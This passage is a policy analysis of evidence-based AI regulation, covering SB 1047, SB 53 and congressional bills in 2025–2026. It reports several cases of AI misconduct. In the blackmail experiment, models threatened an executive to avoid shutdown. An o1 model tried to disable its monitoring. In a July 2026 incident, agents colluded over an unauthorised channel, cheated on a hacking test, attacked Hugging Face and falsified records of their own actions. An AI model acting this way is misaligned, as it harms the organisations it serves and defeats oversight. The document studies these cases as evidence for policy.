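*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to an earlier article by 17 authors, all of whom later signed the *Science* paper. They had said that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that setting the standard too high makes evidence harder to get.

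They first argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published what caused it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. It is easy to check whether a model insults a group of people, but hard to detect subtler prejudice in the associations it makes. Past evidence can also fail to show the risk of an unprecedented disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The companies that would face regulation also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI.

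Casper and colleagues conclude that officials who rely on existing evidence will systematically neglect certain risks. This is plausible, but such evidence can also lead officials to give some risks too much weight. The most prominent early studies of chatbots and biological weapons had no internet-only control group, and people who feared open models cited the studies anyway. A company may also gain publicity by announcing that its new model is dangerously capable.

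Casper and colleagues also argue from history. They print three statements together and ask readers to guess which is which. In the first, from 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In the second, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. The third comes from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

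The comparison shows only that the wording is similar. An industry facing regulation will ask for more evidence whether or not its product is dangerous, so the request is weak evidence of danger. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also famous because the warnings about them were right, and a fairer history would include warnings of harm that never happened. The California report has a similar weakness, since it relies on the same two industries, and some commenters on its draft said its examples left out policy failures.

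The strongest part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems (for example, by banning a use), and process regulation, which limits how they do it (for example, by making them document their tests). Casper and colleagues say that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now, because governments will learn more through it.

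One proposal lists 15 goals for frontier AI regulation. Such regulation could require developers to register their most advanced systems with the government, assess the risks themselves, and pay for an independent assessment. It could also require them to document their security measures and shutdown procedures, report serious incidents, and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. The proposal emphasizes documents because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design flaw can be used against them in a lawsuit.

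Casper and colleagues then compared seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. The European Union met nine of the goals fully and five partly. China and South Korea each met three fully and several others partly. Britain, Canada and the United States each fully met only one, by having a government institute for AI safety. Brazil had only proposals. No jurisdiction had empowered its courts to compare companies' documents. The comparison covers which rules existed, not whether they worked, and leaves out American state law.

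### How much the two sides disagree

The two groups agree on most of what governments should do next. Both want more disclosure, independent testing and legal protection for researchers. Bommasani said in the interview that people have used the desire for evidence to "stymie governance", which is Casper and colleagues' main complaint. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules.

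The 2024 article ended with four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks. Casper and colleagues objected, among other things, that these were too vague for anyone to tell whether researchers had already reached them. The *Science* paper's proposals are more specific, so this objection applies less to them.

They also raised a conflict of interest. Five of the 17 authors, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company World Labs, had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but gave no details. Readers should have known about these ties, but they are weak evidence that the argument is wrong. The *Science* paper proposes obligations for AI companies, which authors trying to protect those companies would be unlikely to do.

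The main disagreement is over how much process regulation costs companies. Casper and colleagues call the risk of burdening some companies with unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. They add that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the goals require. But an independent audit costs more than filling in a form, and companies can withdraw voluntary promises. Companies would also have little reason to lobby against process rules if the burden were trivial.

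Companies may also fear that disclosures will lead to stricter laws or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen, but reply that it would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. That is a good answer to a voter, but a company has every reason to avoid producing evidence that could lead to its regulation.

### Estimates of the risk of extinction

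Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than asking for better evidence, arguing that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, they write that estimating this probability "is not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions.

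Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down because many have, and they can correct their estimates as claims come in. Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction this way. If one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, no record of similar events shows which of them is better at this sort of forecast.

One reply is that officials who reject a rule because nobody knows the probability of a disaster are still implicitly estimating it. The earlier calculation about delaying a model's release works for any rule. Suppose a disaster would be 100,000 times as harmful as a rule is costly, and the rule would prevent it 1% of the time. The rule is then worthwhile if the probability of the disaster is above 0.1%, so an official who rejects it is acting as though the probability were lower than that.

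The reply has a serious weakness, though, because the size of the harm and the effectiveness of the rule are guesses too. If the disaster were 100 million times as harmful as the rule is costly, the threshold would fall to one in a million, and almost any rule would pass. A method this permissive isn't much help to a legislator, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distrust it. The reply works best for cheap measures, and Narayanan seems to accept some of those, since he co-wrote the *Science* paper.

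A different reply is that scientists can sometimes predict a harm before anyone observes it. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. But that prediction relies on well-tested physics, and there is no comparable theory of what advanced AI systems will do. The ozone layer is a better example. According to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues quote, scientists predicted damage to it before they detected any, and the prediction motivated people to look. A speculative warning can therefore be a good reason to collect evidence, even if it is too weak to justify a ban.

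### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, publish and follow a safety protocol, and hire independent auditors. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In a summary for a European legal database, Bustamante reports that Wiener amended the bill substantially in August 2024 in response to advice from industry. He dropped the penalty for perjury and a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

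In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and objected that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

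Newsom did not say what such an analysis would have to show, so nobody could later check whether the evidence had met his standard. He also applied the standard unevenly, because his objection that smaller, specialised models "may emerge" as equally dangerous was a prediction, and he cited no study to support it.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that developers must adopt safety protocols. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill mainly required developers to create, publish and follow such protocols. Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write it.

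Companies and business groups welcomed the veto. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have stifled innovation. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google thanked the governor, who announced the same day that he was working with Li and other experts on "guardrails" for AI. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists Li among the bill's critics. Choosing her made it harder for the industry to dismiss a report in favour of regulation, but also made the report unlikely to support SB 1047 itself.

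### What the experts reported

Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version on 17 June. All three and both lead writers of the California report also signed the *Science* paper, so the two documents should not count as independent support for each other.

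The report took no position on any bill, and it adopted a broader idea of evidence than the veto seemed to call for. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the science of testing AI was too immature for officials to rely only on experiments or observed harms. Their definition of evidence also included historical cases, simulations and tests in which researchers deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving. Under that definition, a policy could be described as evidence-based before anyone had shown that AI had caused or would cause a catastrophe.

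Bommasani and colleagues also summarised what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyber attacks. In some of the tests where OpenAI's o1 model was given signs that it would be shut down, it tried to disable the mechanism monitoring it. They concluded that the evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown, even since their draft in March, but they did not think the misbehaviour in tests posed an immediate danger.

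Much of this evidence came from the companies' own documents. It showed that models were becoming more capable, but not how much harm people could do with them. Measuring that harm would require an uplift study. The evidence was therefore reasonable support for requiring companies to disclose more, but fairly weak support for restricting what they could release. The report also said that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that each view had some evidence behind it. It did not give the single forecast that the term "trajectory analysis" might suggest.

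### From the report to the statute

Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for research. That month, a few weeks after the report came out, Wiener added disclosure and incident-reporting rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a September hearing, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The law that Newsom signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), follows some of those recommendations much more closely than others.

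| Subject | What the report recommended | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Public information about risks, safeguards, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model |
| Independent assessment | Outside evaluation of risks, with legal protection for good-faith researchers | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors, with no duty to hire any and no protection for researchers |
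| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Covers serious dangers that break no law, but only protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; the public may report too |
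| Who is covered | Avoid general thresholds based on company size, and keep thresholds adaptable | The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million; a state department reviews the definitions every year |
| Use of models | Public information about how people use models in practice | Developers state only the uses they intend |

In the law's opening findings, legislators declared that the working group had recommended "sound principles" and repeated several of them from its report almost word for word. The report lists three key instruments for increasing transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The corresponding finding in the law omits third-party evaluations. Legislators also left out the principle that AI policy should draw on a broad range of evidence, and they cut the opening words "Consistent with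 available evidence" from another principle.

The missing reference to third-party evaluations matches the removal of the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to the committee's analysis, legislators dropped the requirement when they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. For models that developers use internally, they replaced public risk assessments with confidential summaries sent to the state.

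These changes to the bill are a useful test because the report stayed the same. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party risk assessment "essential", had raised the possibility of protecting contractors, and had warned against general thresholds based on company size. On all three points, legislators moved away from the experts' position and towards the opposition's. At least one change did fit the report. Legislators limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and the experts had recommended starting with a narrow definition.

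The law also excludes the risk that a model provides information already publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. This exemption may reflect the report's advice to concentrate on marginal risk, as NTIA had done. But the committee lists it among the exemptions that legislators added in response to opponents, and a company would have wanted it even if nobody had written about marginal risk.

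The best sign that the report shaped a specific provision is in the law's rules for updating its scope. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended nearly the same three considerations, calling them "determination time", "measurability" and "external verifiability". The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, and no interest group had much reason to fight over the list.

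### Whether the report made the difference

The simplest account is that Newsom asked for evidence, received it, and signed the bill based on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) partly supports this, describing the law as adopting key elements of the report. But the report does not appear to have increased support in the legislature, which was willing to regulate in both years; only the governor's decision changed. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047.

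Newsom had several other reasons to decide differently, most importantly that SB 53 requires much less of companies. According to its findings, safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the law imposes no duty to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. It also requires no audits, and its maximum penalty is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it a "pared-down successor" to the bill that Newsom vetoed.

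SB 53 also has some of the faults Newsom found in SB 1047. Both bills used the scale of a model's training to decide which developers to cover, and SB 53 adds a revenue threshold that reserves its main duties for large companies. A small company with a dangerous specialised model would escape those duties, which was Newsom's first objection in 2024. The law also doesn't distinguish between models used in high-risk settings and other models. If these objections had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. SB 53 did, however, relax the strict standards he had complained about.

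Company positions also changed, though less than the outcome did. Anthropic, which had given the amended SB 1047 only cautious approval, supported SB 53. CalChamber and two technology trade associations opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further, and two other business groups opposed it outright. These were their positions just after the September amendments, and the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update them.

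Many of the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. It is easier for a governor to sign a law that requires companies to continue a practice than one that requires them to start it. Such a law also stops their competitors from saving money by doing less.

Federal politics had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on risk guidance and said California might need its own approach if Congress failed to act. By September 2025, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Congress had passed no comparable law. New York's legislature had also approved a bill similar to SB 53, which suggests that a state could reach much the same policy without a report commissioned by its governor. The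 comparison is imperfect because New York's legislators could have read the draft of the California report, and by the time their bill became law, they could also copy California's statute.

Newsom rejected a demanding bill without a report and signed a lighter bill with one, so we cannot separate the effect of the report from that of the lighter requirements. To do so, we would need to know what he would have done with a demanding bill after the report, or with a light one before it. The closest example of a demanding bill after the report is the earlier version of SB 53, which included audits and larger penalties. Legislators weakened it before it reached him, evidently because they did not think the experts' support was enough to overcome the opposition.

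Research also can't have been the original source of most of the bill, because SB 1047 already provided for published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. Wiener had wanted them before the working group existed. When he proposed them again, the report gave him a justification that the governor would find hard to reject.

Symbolic use therefore fits the record best. Legislators praised the report and copied its language in the law's findings, but left out the recommendations that provoked the most resistance. There was also some instrumental use, most clearly in the criteria for reviewing definitions and perhaps in the timing of the disclosure rules. Conceptual use is harder to establish. Newsom had already written in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe, so the report's broad idea of evidence may not have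 changed how he thought about the problem.

Symbolic use can still affect whether a bill becomes law. Newsom had publicly demanded evidence, so signing a second bill without any new analysis would have been embarrassing. If Li and her colleagues had advised against new rules, Wiener would have had a much harder time passing even the same light bill. The group's support may well have been necessary, although it clearly wasn't sufficient.

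That influence would have come more from who wrote the report and what they concluded than from the strength of the studies behind it. Nothing in the public record shows legislators strengthening or weakening a provision because one study was better than another. Correspondence from the governor's office could show otherwise, particularly if it revealed that the governor's advisers had told Wiener which provisions they would accept before the report came out, or had changed their minds after reading it.

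## Experiments, incident reports and warnings in Congress, 2025–2026

California's legislators had one expert report to consider, while members of Congress who wanted federal rules in 2026 could cite a laboratory experiment, a real security incident, an independent review of that incident, or a researcher's public resignation. The dates of these sources rule out some explanations of the bills, since a bill introduced in July can't be based on a report published in August.

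### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether AI models would act against the organisations using them. The researchers put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies, gave each an ordinary business task and let it send emails without supervision. In the best-known scenario, the model had access to emails showing that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

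The researchers also varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's, which makes the study more informative than one alarming transcript. But they deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. The 96% figure shows what a model may do in a situation built to invite blackmail, but it offers very little evidence of how often an AI office assistant would do it.

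One result suggests that the fictional scenario made the models behave better. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it wrote that it was being tested. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour.

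A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers had attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urged AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes.

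The complaint about anecdotes applies only partly to the blackmail study, which had many runs and several conditions. The complaint about attributing human traits to models is harder to answer. "Blackmail" implies a motive, but a model might write the threatening email because the affair and the shutdown so obviously fit together as a story. A company that gives such a model access to its email has a problem either way, but the remedy could depend on the cause.

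The head of CeSIA relies on this study in presentations, but in American debates in 2026, people mostly cited real events instead. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate that the summer's AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" demanded a strong response, but named no studies (ARI, 2026). The experiment could still have had a conceptual effect that such a letter would not show, since a senator who had heard about the blackmail would perhaps find a real incident easier to believe.

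### The July incident and the first House bills

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported on 23 July that OpenAI had disclosed the incident days earlier. Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills the same day.

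The first was the Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, it would require audits of AI developers, whose duties would depend on their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

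Much of the bill predates the incident, though the timing makes it look like a response. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had already released. That draft dates from early June and also included $300 million for a Commerce Department office to evaluate frontier models, as Gizmodo reported at the time.

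The second bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, seems even more closely connected to the incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. A reader of the news that week would naturally conclude that the hack had led to the bill.

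However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, 1:07 p.m., when the attack was only just ending and OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. Unless the sponsors knew about it privately, they were already writing the bill for other reasons. The incident could still have affected who agreed to support the bill, how much coverage it received and when it was introduced, since members would have had good reason to introduce a finished bill in the week when reporters were looking for one.

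| Date in 2026 | Action in Congress | New evidence or warnings made public since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Obernolte and Trahan release a draft AI bill | |
| 13 July | Date on the text of the AI Kill Switch Act | |
| 23 July | Members introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's disclosure |
| 30 July | Klobuchar promises a Senate bill with Thune after the recess | |
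| 10 August | House Democrats ask for hearings with AI executives | Anthropic's disclosure of similar incidents |
| 9 September | Two House members announce the Stop Rogue AI Act | The independent review (26 August) and, that same week, the resignation |
| 15 September | Ten House members write to their leaders | Calls by AI executives to slow development |
| 19 November | House members launch an AI safety caucus | |

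The table shows how much happened before anyone outside OpenAI had published an investigation. On 10 August, Rep. Casar's office sent a letter asking Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, for immediate hearings, relying on OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements about their own models (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The request had little chance because, as The Next Web pointed out, members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or compel a witness. Johnson had met Sam Altman in June and favoured a "light touch".

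Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Republican Mike Lawler of New York announced the Stop Rogue AI Act two weeks after the review came out, so the review could have influenced it. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. WLRN reported that the sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of an attack that humans might not notice. They could have made that argument from OpenAI's disclosure alone.

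### What the independent review found

OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to its staff and to transcripts of its agents' actions. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and reported on that work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

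Summarising the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work separately, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test of their hacking skills. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, grew out of this. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents' most common motive was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents also falsified some records of their own actions.

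This is strong evidence that such behaviour can happen without a fictional company or an invented affair. It also answers part of the British criticism, because the investigators looked for motives in a large set of records instead of choosing one vivid exchange. But the records come from a single incident, studied because it had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents behave like this when nobody has a reason to look. The agents were also taking a hacking test, and agents doing other work, such as accounting, might behave very differently.

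OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the review to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly during one week in July. The investigators therefore did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The scope also excluded earlier use of such message boards and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week, both of which OpenAI described later. The investigators took no payment and stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

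### The letter from ten House members

On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, asking them to advance AI legislation urgently. They used the review as evidence, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The table compares the letter's main claims, as news reports describe them, with what the investigators examined.

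| Claim in the letter | Relation to the review |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | Matches the findings |
| Agents falsified records of their actions | Matches, but the falsified records were small, easily noticed trials |
| OpenAI did not notice the attack for about a week | Comes from OpenAI's own disclosure |
| Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents | Comes from those companies' disclosures |
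| Companies' testing protocols are "clearly risky" | The investigators did not assess safeguards |

The members got the figures right, and their conclusion about testing protocols may also be right, since an attack that goes unnoticed for a week is a bad sign. But that conclusion rests mainly on OpenAI's disclosure, the kind of "self-selected public reporting" that the members said Congress couldn't rely on. The limits on the review arguably support their proposals better than its findings do. If a company can decide which questions outside investigators may answer, there is a case for giving that power to someone else.

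Retelling made the findings sound worse. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* says agents falsified records and manipulated logs "to breach systems at Hugging Face". In Greenblatt's account, the agents did this mostly to hide their cheating on the test, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The members closed their letter by warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot", a line that may also have come from outside the review. About two weeks earlier, one of the investigators had written a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, with a subtitle calling the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". "Warning shot" is a common phrase in AI policy, so the similarity could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the members used an investigator's opinion to frame the facts they took from the report.

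The review probably did not create the demand for legislation. Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu had all sponsored bills in July. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) attributes the letter to the attack itself and to later warnings from people at AI companies. The review supplied the letter with precise numbers from a source other than OpenAI, which is a substantiating use in Boswell's sense.

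### A resignation and a Senate bill

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who stayed at the company, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

Many members of Congress responded within days to the safety warnings from Anthropic researchers. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff. Those who responded included members who seldom take part in debates about AI.

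LaCasse soon made a stronger claim in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, writing that Semafor's sources had described a bipartisan Senate bill as "motivated largely by" the resignation. Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar wrote the bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. But in the Semafor article, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) wrote only that the warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. She called the bill "in-the-works" and did not say that the resignation had motivated it.

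The dates support Gold's version. Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, reported on 30 July that Klobuchar and Thune planned to advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess. WLRN traces that bill to one the two senators introduced in 2023. On the schedule Klobuchar promised in July, the bill would have come up in September even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

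Cruz's description of the bill also suggests that Coxon's resignation did not prompt it. He said the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Coxon had warned about AI escaping human control. Coxon could still have led the senators to act sooner or to strengthen particular clauses. A draft from July would help show whether this happened, especially if it lacked the provisions that reporters described in September.

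The resignation is a more convincing explanation for the wider reaction. The review came out on 26 August and Coxon's warning about two weeks later, both after the incident and during a congressional recess. The review contained far more evidence, but the warning seems to have drawn in more new people. This is one of the better natural comparisons in the debate, but it is rough because OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in the same week and members may have needed time to absorb the review.

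Coxon's claim was also not new, since AI executives and researchers had signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023. His similar warning in 2026 got a much larger response, after an incident had made it easier to believe. This suggests that timing mattered more than the quality of the evidence. By resigning, Coxon did add evidence that he was sincere. His resignation is reasonable evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

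OpenAI's Chris Lehane described the moment in language similar to Kingdon's: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

### Arguments against acting on the warnings

In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro made the most detailed case against relying on these warnings. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he argued that estimates such as Hubinger's 10% are not based on data. He added that no model converts AI capabilities into a probability of extinction. He compared the warning to past fears that nanomachines would consume the world or that a particle collider would create a black hole.

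Castro also argued that extinction requires a long chain of events. An AI system would have to become much more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, avoid detection or containment, and overcome every remaining obstacle. If, for illustration, each of these five steps had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. At 30% per step, it would be about 0.2%. The number of steps is therefore little help in estimating the risk without a probability for each one, and the lack of data that undermines Hubinger's number also makes those probabilities hard to defend.

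Castro accepted that AI agents had behaved unexpectedly in tests and that this justified serious investment in security, monitoring and accountability. He objected to slowing AI development, so his argument counts against a pause much more than against the audits in the Frontier Act.

President Trump rejected new rules altogether. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and said that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. In another post that day, he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. People usually find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's own interest, but executives who ask for rules may also expect to influence them.

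Johnson objected that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. His control of the House schedule mattered more than the quality of anyone's evidence. Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026) reported that 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* noted that he instead cancelled a day of votes, and the recess began early.

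### The bills by December 2026

The Senate negotiators considered a fairly demanding bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. By November, Cruz was hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

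Anthropic had meanwhile sent members its own draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion in losses, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, whereas under the Senate's duty of care the developer would have to provide the proof. If studies could not establish whether a model was dangerous, Anthropic's version would therefore generally allow its release, while the Senate's could count the uncertainty against the developer.

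The midterm elections changed the prospects for all these proposals. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that Democrats had won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

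Wiblin, who favours strong rules, thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He expects that overcoming a veto would take another event at least as shocking. This is an advocate's judgement, but he gives these two events the most credit even though he takes research seriously.

On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a press release that gives the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as the reason Congress needed to understand these risks better. It also mentions midterm polling in which more than half of voters called AI a major issue. The members plan to invite independent experts to brief them, so the incidents may have created an audience for later research.

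By early December, members of Congress still had not agreed on a bill or on whether federal law should override state law. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, independent testing and mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals. The article attributes that week's increased urgency to hearings about Nvidia's chief executive and the risk of advanced chips reaching China, which were unrelated to safety research.

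Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. The Democrats will then be able to call hearings and compel witnesses, which Casar and his colleagues could not do in August. Wiblin wants them to make companies say under oath whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish.

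## Research after a rule is adopted: thresholds, codes and compliance audits

While Congress debated a federal AI law, the European Union, California and New York City already had rules in force. Officials who carry out such rules use research to answer narrower questions: which models a rule covers, what counts as adequate safety testing, and whether companies comply. These questions attract less attention than a hearing about human extinction, so researchers might have more influence over the answers.

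### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold imposes extra duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and required companies above it to share their safety test results with the government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶. As the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, the EU and US thresholds served different purposes, so the gap between them does not necessarily reflect a disagreement about danger.

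For most large language models, a rough estimate needs only two numbers:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

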